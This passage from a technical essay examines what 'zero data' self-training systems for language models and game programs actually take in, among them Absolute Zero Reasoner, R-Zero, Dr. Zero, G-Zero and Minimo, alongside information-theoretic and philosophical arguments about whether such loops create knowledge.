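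The information a learner already has matters as much as its computing power. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies epiplexity to simulated market crises. A risk model can learn about crises from a deterministic simulator because it sees only the simulated paths and has to discover the pattern behind them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the paths given that code can collapse.

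Epiplexity measures structure of any kind, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task. For example, they wrote out the same chess games in two ways, with either the moves or the final board position first. The order makes no difference to Shannon information, but the board-first version had higher epiplexity, perhaps because the model had to work out how each position could have arisen. When they fine-tuned both models on two new tasks, the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage in a position, but only as good as the other at solving chess puzzles.

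Epiplexity doesn't measure truth either. A detailed simulator of imaginary physics could have as much of it as an accurate one.

### Accessible information

Studying a particular task requires a measure with a target. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* offers one and introduces it with a search problem. A mark lies at position $M$, which is equally likely to be any of $n$ positions. The data are a list of $n$ entries, with a 1 at the mark and 0 everywhere else. The complete list identifies $M$, so it contains $\log_2 n$ bits about $M$.

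A learner who can inspect only the first $b$ entries finds the mark with probability $b/n$. Otherwise, the mark is equally likely to be at any of the remaining $n-b$ positions, and the learner still lacks $\log_2(n-b)$ bits. On average, the record of the inspected entries, $T_b$, therefore provides

$$I(M;T_b)=\log_2 n-\frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)\ \text{bits}.$$

With 1,024 positions, the list contains 10 bits about the mark. After 256 entries, the learner has

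$$10-\tfrac{768}{1024}\times\log_2 768\approx 2.81\ \text{bits}.$$

This is an average over a one-in-four chance of getting all 10 bits and a three-in-four chance of getting only 0.42. After 512 entries, the learner has 5.5 bits on average, and after all 1,024, the full 10. The list and the 10-bit limit from the data processing inequality stay the same throughout.

Zenil and colleagues generalise this to any limit on computation. Let $\mathcal A_b$ be the set of procedures that a learner can run on a budget $b$. The accessible information is the most that any of these procedures can extract about $M$ from the data $D$ and background information $B$:

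$$I^{\text{acc}}_b(M;D,B)=\sup_{A\in\mathcal A_b} I\big(M;A(D,B)\big)\le I(M;D,B).$$

A bigger computing budget only adds procedures, so it never reduces accessible information. That information can rise towards the ceiling but not above it. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the ceiling is a poor guide to choosing a method, because a theorem prover and a simple statistical estimator both stay below it even if one finds far more information.

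The definition works less well for a single mathematical question. A conjecture is either true or false, so the answer has no entropy, and both sides of the inequality are zero before and after someone proves it. Letting $M$ vary over many problems, such as the factors of a randomly chosen number, avoids this, but the measure then describes a general skill rather than a particular discovery. The measure is also based on the best procedure in the set, even if nobody has found it, and finding it can be most of the work.

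### Three senses of creating knowledge

A person who asks whether a loop creates knowledge may be asking whether it learns new facts about the world, such as the melting point of an alloy that nobody has measured. Such a fact is contingent, meaning it could have been otherwise, and a learner has to get it from the world or from data that bear on it. By the data processing inequality, a loop whose data and machinery carry no information about the melting point can do no better than guess.

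The question may instead be whether the loop lets the learner work out new consequences of what it already has. The return value of a Python program and a winning move in chess both follow from rules that the loop had from the start. The theorems limit the learner only to what its inputs imply, and no real learner comes near that limit for rules as rich as Python's. In practice, learners are limited by computing time and by how they represent the problem. Epiplexity and accessible information are both attempts to measure this kind of progress.

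Another question is whether the loop finds results that are new to humanity. That depends on what people have already written down, which the theorems have no term for, so they set no separate limit here. A new theorem follows from old axioms, while a new melting point needs a measurement, but either can be new to humanity. A model can also learn to use a consequence that mathematicians have known for centuries, which is new only to the model. Establishing that a result is new to humanity requires a search of the existing literature. This search is especially important for a language model because the same literature was probably part of its pretraining data.

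Some facts about the world can be worked out from others. Suppose one document in a model's training data gives the length of a steel bridge at 0°C as 1,000 metres, and another says that steel expands by 12 millionths of its length per degree. If the bridge can expand freely, its length at 30°C will be about 1,000.36 metres. A model training on its own outputs could work out this fact about a real bridge without any new data, even if nobody had ever written it down. It could not work out from these two documents whether the bridge has rusted since.

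Zenil and colleagues similarly distinguish two ways in which a learner can be open-ended. It can uncover what its evidence already implies, by searching more deeply or representing the evidence differently, or it can change the evidence by taking new measurements. Science alternates between the two, because a calculation often suggests which experiment to run next. A loop with no new input can only do the first, though it may do a great deal of it.

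### Is deduction informative?

Philosophers have long debated whether logical deduction can add information. On a standard account, the information in a statement is the set of possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid argument rules out only possibilities the premises already rule out, so it adds no information.

Suppose Anna or Ben has a key, the door is open if Anna has one, and the door is open if Ben has one. It follows that the door is open. There are eight possible situations, depending on whether Anna has a key, whether Ben has a key, and whether the door is open. The three premises rule out five of them, and the door is open in the remaining three. The conclusion rules out four, all of which the premises already rule out.

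In 1945, the philosopher Carl Hempel wrote that any mathematical theorem contains nothing objectively new compared with its postulates, though it may be "psychologically new" to us. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction" in 1973. If deduction adds no factual content, he asked, "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes both passages, along with a reply from Michael Dummett. Dummett argued that, on the standard account, anyone who accepted a theory's axioms would thereby know all its theorems, and mathematics would be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper".

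Hintikka's answer was to distinguish surface information from depth information. Hintikka (2005), in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, explains that some possibilities a statement excludes look open until a chain of inferences shows that they are not. Deduction can increase surface information, which includes these apparent possibilities, but not depth information, which leaves them out. Hintikka suggests measuring surface information by the difficulty of eliminating the apparent possibilities. Both kinds count as factual information in the sense that they influence an agent's decisions.

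D'Agostino and Floridi keep the idea of degrees of depth but object that Hintikka's earlier theory covers too few deductions. His theory treats propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", as completely uninformative because a mechanical procedure can settle any question in it. They point out that this procedure is usually too slow to be useful. A table of all possibilities has 8 rows for 3 basic statements, but about $1.3\times10^{30}$ rows for 100. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the general problem, though nobody has proved this. It seems odd to claim that we already have a conclusion's information if we could never find out that it is there.

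Their alternative starts from what a reasoner must do to reach the conclusion. To show that the door is open, a reasoner supposes first that Anna has a key, then that Ben has one, and finds in each case that the door is open. The premises state neither supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary assumptions virtual information, and count a deduction as wholly uninformative only if it needs none. An algorithm can check whether a conclusion follows without virtual information in time that grows with the square of the problem's length $n$. Other arguments need suppositions within suppositions, nested to some depth $k$. For each fixed depth, the time needed grows no faster than $n^{2k+2}$, which is $n^4$ for depth one and $n^6$ for depth two. Allowing every depth gives the whole of propositional logic, for which the time needed grows exponentially.

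This hierarchy has the same form as accessible information, in that the premises stay fixed and a larger budget makes more of their consequences accessible. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore disagree with Hempel that "psychologically new" is an adequate description. On their account, the difficulty of a deduction depends on the problem and the resources available, so it would be the same for any reasoner with those resources, human or not.

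### Is reaching a consequence only retrieval?

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that a loop without new data only retrieves what was already there. The search for the mark doesn't answer this objection, because the mark's position is written in the list, and reading further down the list to find it is retrieval.

Factoring, which Zenil and colleagues also mention, is a better test. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but they aren't stored in it. Dividing it by each prime in turn shows that the 23rd, 83, divides it exactly, giving 97. Checking the answer takes a single multiplication. For numbers hundreds of digits long, multiplying the factors is still easy, but finding them can be so hard that widely used forms of encryption rely on the difficulty. Anyone who says that whoever has the number already has the information in its factors must explain why an eavesdropper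 can't use it. Finzi and colleagues make the same point with their measure, which, unlike Shannon information, gives different results depending on whether the primes or their product come first.

A factorisation or a proof rules out no possibility that the premises left open, so in that sense it is never new. But a person who has proved a thousand theorems from the axioms of geometry can do more than one who has only the axioms, and people usually care about what a model can do when they ask whether training on its own outputs has improved it.

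Retrieval is a more serious worry when we try to explain a particular gain. AlphaZero had no human games to draw on, so it had to work out its strategy by playing. On the elicitation view, training may have made a pretrained language model better at recalling solutions it had already seen but no better at deriving new ones. Either change would raise its test score, so we need a controlled experiment to tell them apart.

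## What systems described as "zero data" take in

Researchers can remove an input in an experiment only if they have noticed it, so it helps to list the inputs that published systems use. Many of these systems have "zero" in their names. *LongZero* (2026), which trains language models to reason over long documents, traces learning without human data to self-play programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero.

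### AlphaGo Zero and the blank slate

The first AlphaGo learned from records of games between strong human players before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017, skipped the human games. It began by playing at random. After three days of training it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver and his colleagues titled their paper "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", but they also listed the domain knowledge that the program did use:

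- The rules of Go determine which moves are legal, what position follows from a sequence of moves, and when a game ends.
- Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the scoring rules that suits computers, decides who has won.
- The program receives each position as a 19×19 image, and the network has a structure that suits a grid.
- Go stays the same if the board is rotated or reflected, so the training software turned and mirrored the positions to get more examples from each one.

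Silver and colleagues wrote that the program used no other domain knowledge. It did not rule out moves that fill a player's own "eyes" (protected gaps that keep a group of stones alive), which beginners soon learn to avoid. The list covers only knowledge about Go, so it omits general engineering decisions, such as the rule that a new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55 percent of their games.

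In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had long argued that AI needs more built-in structure, disputed the idea that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate. The program chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores likely continuations and tallies how well each one turns out. Engineers wrote this procedure rather than having the program learn it from games. Marcus made a similar point about the network's convolutional layers, which treat a local pattern the same way wherever it appears on the board. He took the program's success as evidence that built-in machinery helps.

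Silver and colleagues have a good case if they claim only that nobody taught the program how to play well. It had no opening book and no human games to copy. Their next program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm and without using rotations and reflections, which suggests that the symmetry was helpful but not necessary. But AlphaZero kept the tree search, so its success does not answer Marcus's main objection. The search also depends on rules that give the exact position after every move, which many problems outside board games lack.

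The two sides disagreed because Marcus counted everything the engineers had built, while Silver and colleagues counted only knowledge of Go. For the language models in this section, "zero data" refers to what developers supply after pretraining. AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights, whereas these models had already been trained on a large part of the web.

### Absolute Zero Reasoner

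The Python loop in the earlier sections is modelled on Absolute Zero Reasoner. Zhao and colleagues print its prompts, checks and settings, so we can list what it takes in unusually completely. Their main runs start from two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a variant with extra training on code.

Zhao and colleagues chose three types of task, all built from a program, an input and an output. In deduction, the solver predicts the output, as in the sliding-window example. In abduction, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. For the sliding-window program and an output of 4, the list 5, 5, 5, 5 with a limit of 1 would work. The interpreter runs the program on the proposed input and accepts any input that gives the right output. In induction, the solver has to write the program from half of a set of input-output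 pairs and a short message about the function. The interpreter tests this program on all the pairs, including those the solver was not given, which discourages programs that only store the visible answers.

The proposer's instructions do more than name the task type. They describe each task as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", call for a program that finishes within ten seconds, and list suitable topics, including trees, heaps, graphs, dynamic programming, recursion and backtracking. The prompt also includes six of the proposer's earlier programs, with an instruction to write something different. The list of topics contains very little information by itself, but it works by selecting from what the pretrained model already knows, such as what "dynamic programming" means and how to write examples of it.

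Before training begins, the base model writes a first stock of tasks. The software shows it the starter program (the identity function) only while that stock is empty. Zhao and colleagues say the base model could start the loop without this program. They included it to show that developers could start from existing programs.

The two-run check and the list of fifteen banned modules also affect the reward. A proposal that fails either one, or that raises an error, counts as badly formatted and gets −1, which trains the proposer to stop making such proposals. The solver gets −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for an answer that breaks the format. The format, in which the model writes out its reasoning before a marked final answer, comes from DeepSeek's R1 model.

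Zhao and colleagues imposed the ban to protect the computer and to keep programs deterministic, but it also limits how an accepted program could give the model facts about the world that no rule of Python implies, such as today's date. The banned list includes the modules that read the clock and the machine's settings, and the prompt forbids reading files or making network requests. Under these restrictions, what a program returns follows from its text, its input and the rules of the language. A small gap remains because a program could still import a library that stores measured values, if one were installed.

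Benchmark scores also influenced the design. Besides the error-prediction task, Zhao and colleagues tried making the proposer build new programs from old ones, giving it extra rewards for complex or unusual programs, and removing comments from programs before the solver saw them. They dropped each idea when it didn't help or made results worse.

The preprint abstract by Zhao and colleagues says that the model learns "without relying on any external data". The NeurIPS version of that sentence says "any external human or distillation data", where distillation data means the outputs of another model. The new wording better fits the inventory of what the system takes in, although the abstract still says later that training took place entirely without external data.

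### What the results suggest about the prior

Zhao and colleagues ran the same procedure with the same settings on several starting models. The table gives the overall average, the mean of a coding average (three benchmarks) and a mathematics average (six benchmarks). The figures for Qwen2.5 14B come from applying the same averaging to its individual scores.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain in points |
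|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

The score of 50.4 was higher than the 48.6 of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. By this measure, the self-proposed tasks were at least as useful as a large human-made collection.

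The prompts, interpreter, filters and reward rule were the same in every row, so apart from luck, the spread in gains must come from the starting models. Zhao and colleagues also report results for SimpleRL-Zoo, which trains on human data, a curated set of mathematics problems. It raised Llama by 4.5 points and Qwen2.5 7B by 6.5. Llama gained less than Qwen2.5 7B from both kinds of training, so its small gain is probably not specific to the self-proposed tasks.

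Which property of the starting model matters is less clear. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining text and in much else. Qwen2.5 and its Coder variant are a cleaner comparison, and the variant, which had extra training on code, gained more at both 7 and 14 billion parameters. That training could have made the model better at learning from the loop, or given it more ability that its initial scores didn't reveal.

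Before the loop, the 14-billion-parameter Coder model averaged 20.2 in mathematics, barely more than the 18.8 of the 3-billion-parameter Coder model. On Minerva, one of the six mathematics benchmarks, it scored 10.7 against the smaller model's 18.4. Given its size, the larger model presumably had more mathematical ability than these scores showed, so part of its rise to 43.0 may have come from eliciting that ability. Zhao and colleagues conclude that bigger models gain more, but if the larger model's starting score understated its ability, this comparison overstates the effect of size.

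The spread also depends on whether one measures gains in points or relative to the starting score. The 14-billion-parameter Coder model gained about four times as many points as Llama, but in mathematics both roughly doubled their scores, Llama from 3.4 to 6.8 and the Coder model from 20.2 to 43.0. Some of the benchmarks are also small. Each year's AIME, an American mathematics contest, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points on that benchmark. And if some of the test questions were in a model's pretraining text, training might simply have made it better at recalling them.

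The table therefore supports only the conclusion that the size of the gain depends heavily on the pretrained model. It cannot show that the gain was already in the prior, just as a student with a better grounding in mathematics may learn more from a course without already knowing its contents.

### Labels from a majority vote

Absolute Zero Reasoner needs tasks whose answers an interpreter can check. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) describes a loop without one. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and a second copy, the Solver, answers each problem ten times. The Solver's most frequent answer becomes the label.

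The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree with the label. If $\hat p$ is the share that agree, the reward before any penalty is

$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|.$$

A problem with five matching answers out of ten earns 1, and one with seven earns 0.6. The software then subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups problems with similar wording, measuring the overlap with BLEU, a score designed to evaluate machine translation. If a quarter of the batch falls in one group, each problem in that group loses 0.25, so a problem with seven matching answers ends up with 0.35. A badly formatted problem earns 0.

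After training the Challenger, the software has it write 8,000 candidate problems. The software keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the label, and trains the Solver to reproduce the label. The designers chose this difficulty range based on earlier research. It also removes some ambiguous problems, because the Solver's answers to these tend to vary.

The prompt adds information too. It describes the Challenger as an expert setter of competition problems, lists fields of mathematics to draw on, and asks for a problem that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve. It also tells the Challenger to avoid famous contest problems, but nothing checks that it does. The repetition penalty compares problems only with others in the same batch, so the Challenger could reproduce a problem from its pretraining data and still receive the full reward.

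The difficulty reward steers the Challenger towards problems that the Solver often answers inconsistently, where a vote among its answers is least reliable. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answer samples of the problems and treated its answers as correct. The labels chosen by vote matched GPT-4o's answers 79 percent of the time after the first iteration, 69 percent after the second and 63 percent after the third. A separate check with Google's Gemini gave 71, 56 and 49 percent. Neither model took part in the training.

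Even so, the Solver improved. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 percent (the abstract gives a slightly smaller gain, 6.49 points). On any one problem, training on the vote can only strengthen the answer the Solver already gives most often. If five answers are 77 and three are 75, training makes 77 more likely, whichever is right. The improvement on other problems must therefore come from something more general, such as more consistent reasoning, or habits that the Solver shows on some problems and learns to use on others. The 15-round run in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* showed that the improvement also had a limit.

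As in Absolute Zero Reasoner, the gains for other starting models differed by model family, but here the larger model in each family gained less. Qwen3-4B gained 7.4 points and Qwen3-8B gained 5.1, while the Llama-derived OctoThinker-3B and OctoThinker-8B gained 2.7 and 2.1.

Crescent, a simpler system presented in *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also relies on voting. It uses a "bait prompt" to get a model to write mathematics questions, then has the model generate more and rejects those too similar to earlier ones. The model answers the remaining questions, and a majority vote supplies the labels. Fine-tuning on the resulting question-answer pairs improved the model's mathematical reasoning and preserved its general performance. Training weaker models on these pairs was also more effective than using existing methods that expand a seed dataset.

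Sun and colleagues describe this as improvement with "zero external supervision signals", which is reasonable if supervision means labelled examples or help from another model. But the bait prompt still sets the subject, and the rule against near-duplicates determines which questions count as different. Everything mathematical in the questions and answers comes from pretraining.

### Search results, hints and a ready-made judge

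The tasks in the systems above are about mathematics or code, where a model could in principle work out every answer from the problem itself, but general-knowledge questions need facts. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives both the proposer and the solver a search engine over a copy of the English Wikipedia. The proposer searches and writes a question with an answer, and the solver tries to answer it by searching. A question may need a single fact or up to four linked facts, or "hops", as when a question about a film director requires finding the film first.

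The proposer's own answer is the label. The difficulty reward works much as it does in Absolute Zero Reasoner, with five attempts per question, so it discourages trivial questions and some questions with wrong answers. The prompt also requires the retrieved passages or the starting material to support each hop and the final answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that these measures reduce wrong and ambiguous answers but do not eliminate them.

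On seven question-answering benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter version answered 32.6 percent of questions correctly on average. Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human-written questions and answers, averaged 32.7 percent. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 37.2 and 38.4 percent. The paper's title includes "without Training Data", but the text mostly uses the more precise phrase "without curated QA training data". People wrote Wikipedia, and they also wrote several of the benchmarks, including HotpotQA, from Wikipedia articles, so the search engine gives the agent access to many of the facts it needs. Search-R1 has the same access, which makes the comparison fair, but a higher score doesn't mean the weights now contain more facts. The agent may just have become better at searching, or at reading what it finds, and Yue and colleagues say their evaluation does not separate these.

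Dr. Zero also gives a clear example of a benchmark acting as an input. Yue and colleagues trained both versions for three iterations, and their main results use the iteration with the highest average on the test sets. This was the third for the smaller model and the second for the larger one, whose average fell to 36.0 percent by the third. The choice adds only 1.2 points to the larger model's result, but it means the test questions helped decide which model they presented.

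Open-ended writing has neither an interpreter nor a single correct answer on which votes could agree. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace the verifier with a measure of how much a hint changes the model's mind. A Proposer writes a question and a hint, and a Generator answers without seeing the hint. The software then calculates how probable the Generator finds its own answer with and without the hint. For an answer with tokens $a_1,\ldots,a_T$, the Proposer's reward is based on

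$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ln \pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\ln \pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big],$$

where $q$ is the question, $h$ is the hint and $\pi$ is the probability that the Generator assigns. Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of 0.9 without the hint and 0.3 with it. Then $\delta=\ln(0.9/0.3)\approx1.10$. If the hint tells the Generator only what it already knew, the two probabilities are about equal and $\delta$ is close to zero. Hand-written penalties reduce the reward for hints longer than 200 characters and for repetitive questions.

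The Generator then answers again with the hint, and training teaches it to prefer this answer to the first, even when no hint is present. Nothing outside the two models checks that the second answer is better. For example, a Generator that would have named Canberra as the capital of Australia might name Sydney if the hint is that the capital is the country's largest city. The misleading hint would make $\delta$ large. The software discards the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$, which would remove some cases like this one, though Huang and colleagues introduced the cutoff mainly to keep training stable. Their proof that the method approaches the best possible Generator assumes that few of the preferred answers are worse.

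Despite this weakness, G-Zero raised scores on open-ended and mathematical benchmarks, including gains of 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and 5.21 points on the 2025 AIME. Huang and colleagues attribute the mathematical gains to habits of careful reasoning that carry over from open-ended tasks. G-Zero trains without an interpreter, search engine or outside judge, and its inputs are the prior and what the designers wrote. Among these language-model systems, it is therefore one of the closest to a closed loop in the strict sense of Zenil and colleagues.

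Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, also use "from zero data" for a loop without fixed answers, but theirs has a Judge. The Judge begins as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model built on Llama, while the Challenger and Solver in the main experiments are Qwen models. The loop then trains the Judge on pairs of answers whose ranking the designers assume in advance. For instance, they assume that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer well. J-Zero beat R-Zero and G-Zero and continued to improve for at least ten iterations, but unlike them it started with a model already trained to score answers. The paper also compares J-Zero with a version whose Judge stays frozen. This measures the benefit of updating the Judge, but not the benefit of starting with a trained reward model, because both versions do.

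J-Zero fails Liu and colleagues' conditions for a self-evolving loop because it uses a reward model, but it is closed by Schaul's definition.

### Why a simulator adds more than rules

An interpreter can check more than numerical answers. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that understand images without using any outside pictures. One role invents a visual idea and a question about it, another writes code that draws the image, and a third answers the question. The drawing software contributes rules of geometry and layout, such as where a circle with a given centre and radius goes, but no information about what a particular street looks like.

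Zhao and colleagues mention that world simulators could replace their interpreter, and robotics researchers already train language models in physics simulators. SimpleVLA-RL (2025) starts with a language model that can process images and has learned to write a robot arm's movements as tokens. The model receives a simulated scene and an instruction, such as putting a bowl on a plate. A physics engine computes the effect of each movement, and the model earns a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. This is not a zero-data method, because the model first learns to imitate human demonstrations.

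A falling ball shows how an interpreter differs from a simulator. If air resistance is negligible, a ball dropped from a height $h$ takes $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds to land, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From 20 metres, this is 2.02 seconds on Earth, where $g$ is about 9.81 metres per second squared, and 4.97 seconds on the Moon, where it is 1.62. A Python interpreter would run a model's program with either value, because the arithmetic is correct in both cases. A simulator with $g$ set to 9.81 would reject the Moon's answer. If it accepted any time within 5 percent of its own, the acceptable values of $g$ would range from about 8.9 to 10.9. Training on its verdicts would push the model towards Earth's gravity even if the model had never read about it.

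The value of $g$ at the Earth's surface could have been different, so someone had to measure it. Some details of an interpreter could also have been different, but people chose them, and the language's specification defines them. For example, integer division of −7 by 2 gives −4 in Python, which rounds down, and −3 in C.

The data processing inequality limits what a model can learn from a simulator. A model trained on a million simulated falls can learn no more about Earth's gravity than the value a programmer entered. It can still learn a lot about the consequences of that value, such as how a stack of objects topples, which is useful in the same way as practice with a code interpreter.

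Simulators can also pass on mistakes. If a simulator sets the coefficient of friction between a block and a table at 0.5 when the real value is 0.3, a block that starts sliding at 2 metres per second stops after 0.41 metres in the simulator and 0.68 metres on the real table. A model trained only in that simulator would learn the wrong distance, and more training there would not correct it. Some simulator values are convenient defaults rather than measurements. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, sets sliding friction to 1 unless the user changes it.

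Whether a simulator's constants are new to a language model depends on the model's training data. The value of $g$ appears on many web pages, so a simulator adds little by including it. The mass of a particular robot's gripper may not appear on any, so a simulator that includes it could be the model's only source.

### The inputs side by side

The table below shows which of the eight kinds of input each system uses. An extra column lists inputs that fit none of these kinds, such as Dr. Zero's search engine and J-Zero's Judge. A dash marks an input with no known role in that system. None of the eight systems uses a proof checker.

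| System | Game rules | Code interpreter | Proof checker | Simulator | Prompts | Hand-written filters and penalties | Pretrained prior | Benchmark scores | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | – | – | – | – | 55 percent rule for new networks | – | – | Tree search, board symmetry |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | – | Yes | – | – | Instructions, optional seed program | Banned modules, two-run check, format penalties | Yes | Guided the design | – |
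| R-Zero | – | – | – | – | Instructions | Difficulty window, repetition penalty | Yes | – | – |
| Crescent | – | – | – | – | Bait prompt | Removal of near-duplicates | Yes | – | – |
| Dr. Zero | – | – | – | – | Instructions | Difficulty and format rewards | Yes | Matched the choice of iteration | Search engine, Wikipedia |
| G-Zero | – | – | – | – | Instructions | Length and repetition penalties, cutoff on $\delta$ | Yes | – | – |
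| J-Zero | – | – | – | – | Instructions | Repetition penalty, format check | Yes | – | Ready-made reward model |
| SimpleVLA-RL | – | – | – | Yes | Task instructions | – | Yes | – | Human demonstrations |

Every system in the table that trains a language model starts from a pretrained model and uses hand-written prompts. They differ mostly in where the verdicts come from. Absolute Zero Reasoner gets them from an interpreter, and SimpleVLA-RL gets them from a simulator. R-Zero and Crescent count votes, Dr. Zero uses the proposer's own answer, and G-Zero measures the effect of a hint.

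An inventory like this shows which inputs were present, but not how much each one mattered. An input's size is a poor guide to its importance. The identity function and the list of programming topics are both tiny, but the identity function is optional, according to Zhao and colleagues, while the list may have influenced every task that the proposer wrote. Counting the filled cells in a row is no better, since one column may matter more than all the others together.

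Inputs can also depend on each other. Suppose a model with a good prior gains 10 points from a loop with an interpreter, but gains nothing if developers remove either the interpreter or the prior. Each removal eliminates the same 10 points, so adding the two effects would double-count the gain, and crediting either input with all of it would ignore the other. The measured effect of removing one input depends on which other inputs remain.

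## Loops that start from random weights

Every loop in the inventory that trains a language model starts from a pretrained one, so pretraining could always explain part of the gain. Researchers can rule this out only by starting from random weights, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. A few groups have tried this with networks that prove theorems or predict text.

### From axioms to proofs

In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Poesia, Broman and colleagues built an agent called Minimo that starts with random weights and the axioms of one field (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). The axioms are written for Peano, a formal system that lists the legal steps at each point in a proof. One small transformer both proposes conjectures and guides the search for proofs.

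An untrained network produces gibberish, so the software lets it choose only tokens that could continue a well-formed statement. Many of the resulting statements are false, such as 2 + 1 = 0, and at first the proof search succeeds on only 10 to 20 percent of all statements. But a failed search often proves something else along the way, such as 2 + 1 = 3. The software relabels that result as the goal and trains the network on its proof. Without the relabelling, the network drifted towards proposing only statements that were easy to prove.

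After five rounds of 200 conjectures each, Minimo had become better at proving theorems that people had chosen. Poesia and colleagues tested it on 35 theorems from a 1952 logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and on ten levels of the Natural Number Game, a tutorial for the proof checker Lean. It had not trained on any of these. Only the final version could prove that adding $m$ to the successor of $n$ gives the successor of $n+m$, which requires induction on the right variable.

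All these theorems follow from the axioms Minimo started with, so it got better at deriving consequences of what it already had. Its progress was limited because it cannot store a proved theorem and use it in later proofs. Its harder conjectures were mostly longer ones. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof (nine steps) was a trivial equation padded with multiplications by the identity element, the group's equivalent of 1.

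### Learning from random computation

Minimo's tests used the same axioms as its training. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) asked whether training on artificial data can help with data from elsewhere. Bloem passed random characters through small neural networks with random weights and trained a transformer to predict the output. Bloem never trained the small networks and kept replacing them with new random ones.

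Bloem argues that the data processing inequality doesn't rule out a benefit, because data are valuable for their structure rather than their information content. Passing a random string through a computation may reduce its information, but it adds patterns, such as recurring characters, and some of these patterns are common in other data too.

After training the transformer on about 20 million artificial sequences, Bloem tested it on English Wikipedia, a German book and program code without any further training. It did substantially better on these than a Markov model, which predicts by counting what followed each short run of characters earlier in the same passage. It did worse than the Markov model on most of the artificial test sets. It also failed some simple tasks, such as predicting six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse, so Bloem calls the word "universal" in the title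 "a slight overstatement".

### A generator that learns what to write

Bloem's data source did not change as the transformer improved. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, made the source learn too, which turned the idea into a self-training loop. They start two transformers, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes programs, a simple machine runs them and prints bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255), and the learner predicts each byte from the ones before it.

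The machine is a universal Turing machine, so it could run any program with enough time and memory. Its language has eight instructions, which move left or right along a row of cells, add or subtract 1, start or end a loop, read a random byte, and print the current cell. For example, the program `+[.++]` raises the first cell from 0 to 1, then enters a loop that prints the cell and adds 2 for as long as the cell isn't zero. It prints 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Cells wrap around at 256, so 255 is followed by 1, and the program runs until the machine cuts it off. The machine ignores unmatched brackets, so any string of instructions is a valid program, and even an untrained generator produces output for the learner to train on.

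In each round, the software pools new programs with old ones and with slightly altered copies of successful ones. The learner takes one training step on their output, and the generator gets a reward for each program. Difficulty would be a natural basis for this reward, as in several of the systems above, but a program can be as hard to predict as one likes simply by printing random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been moving. In round $e$, program $i$ with output $y_i$ earns

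$$r_i=\Big|\big\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal L(y_i;\theta_e),\; P_e\odot(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\big\rangle\Big|.$$

$\theta_e$ is the learner's current list of weights, and $\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}$ is the list from halfway through training so far. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal L$ gives the rate at which the learner's loss on the output would rise as each weight increased. $P_e$ scales each weight by the training algorithm's current step size for it. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

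Consider a learner with only two weights, leaving out the scaling. Since the halfway point, training has raised the first weight by 0.3 and lowered the second by 0.1, so the difference in the formula is $(-0.3,\,0.1)$. A program with gradient $(-2,\,1)$ would benefit from more of the same changes and earns $0.6+0.1=0.7$. A program with gradient $(1,\,3)$ would benefit from unrelated changes and earns $|-0.3+0.3|=0$. If the learner has already mastered a program, the gradient is close to zero and so is the reward. Random bytes should also earn little, because learning one random string doesn't help with the next.

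Because of the absolute value, a program with gradient $(2,\,-1)$ also earns 0.7, even though recent training has made the learner worse at it. Cowsik and colleagues tried a version without the absolute value, which did worse on most datasets but slightly better on web text and C code.

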